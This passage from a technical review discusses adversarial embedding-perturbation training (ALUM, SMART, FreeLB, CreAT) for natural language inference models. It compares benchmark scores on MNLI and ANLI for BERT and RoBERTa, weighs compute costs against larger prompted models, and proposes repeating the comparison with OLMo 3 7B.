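The choice of perturbation also matters. Over three fine-tuning runs of BERT-base with each method, MNLI scores were 84.3 with ordinary training, 84.1 with random perturbations and 85.2 with adversarial ones, so the extra backward pass helped on that task. In pretraining, FreeLB's perturbations scored about the same on HellaSwag as ordinary training for the same number of steps (42.7 and 42.6), while CreAT's scored 43.8.

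The best argument for these methods is that they add compute only during training, while a larger model needs more compute every time someone uses it. BERT-base with ALUM matches BERT-large on ANLI with a third of the parameters. Qwen3.8 scores 19 points higher than the released RoBERTa-large on ANLI, but it has about 76 times as many parameters.

A small fine-tuned model is still more accurate on the ordinary task. SMART's RoBERTa scores 91.1 on MNLI's seen genres and plain RoBERTa-large scores 90.2, while none of the eight prompted models exceeds 89.3. Fine-tuning RoBERTa is therefore cheaper and more accurate for labeling millions of pairs resembling MNLI's, but a prompted model is the obvious choice for someone with a few thousand difficult pairs and no training data. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis ran their whole study, including the fine-tuning, in about 59 GPU-hours plus 126 dollars of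 paid queries. These figures exclude pretraining, which the language models' developers had already paid for.

### Embedding-space training of large language models

Madaan and colleagues, Perez and colleagues, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis all tested large language models on ANLI, but none compared a model trained on perturbed embeddings with one trained without them. So their scores don't show whether or how much the method would help models of this size. The largest model in the ANLI comparisons by Jiang, Liu, Wu and their colleagues is DeBERTa-large, which is roughly one-sixtieth the size of Qwen3.8.

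The share of errors that adversarial training removes is steady enough to give a rough forecast. If it also removed 4 per cent of the errors of a model like Qwen3.8, the model's ANLI accuracy would rise from 75.2 to about 76.2. A gain that small would be hard to detect on ANLI. If exactly one of the two versions of the model were correct on 10 per cent of the 3,200 test examples, the 95 per cent margin for the difference would be 1.1 points, not counting variation between training runs.

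There are reasons to expect smaller gains from adversarial training with prompted models. SMART is meant to reduce overfitting when a model is fine-tuned on a few thousand labels, and a prompted model has no fine-tuning stage to regularise. Developers could apply the penalty during pretraining instead, as in ALUM, but it would more than double the compute for each step it covered. They would have to weigh that against using the same compute for additional ordinary training. Liu and colleagues found that continued ordinary pretraining did not improve RoBERTa on MNLI or sentiment, which made ALUM's gain attractive. The 10-point gap between the two OLMo models suggests that for current language models, the ordinary alternative of training a larger model still improves results.

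OLMo 3 7B would be a good model for repeating the comparison of ordinary, random-noise and adversarial training proposed earlier for RoBERTa-large. Its pretraining data are public, so researchers could check for leaked examples, and its zero-shot ANLI score of 51.4 leaves plenty of room for improvement. They should set the perturbation radius from measured distances between the model's word embeddings.
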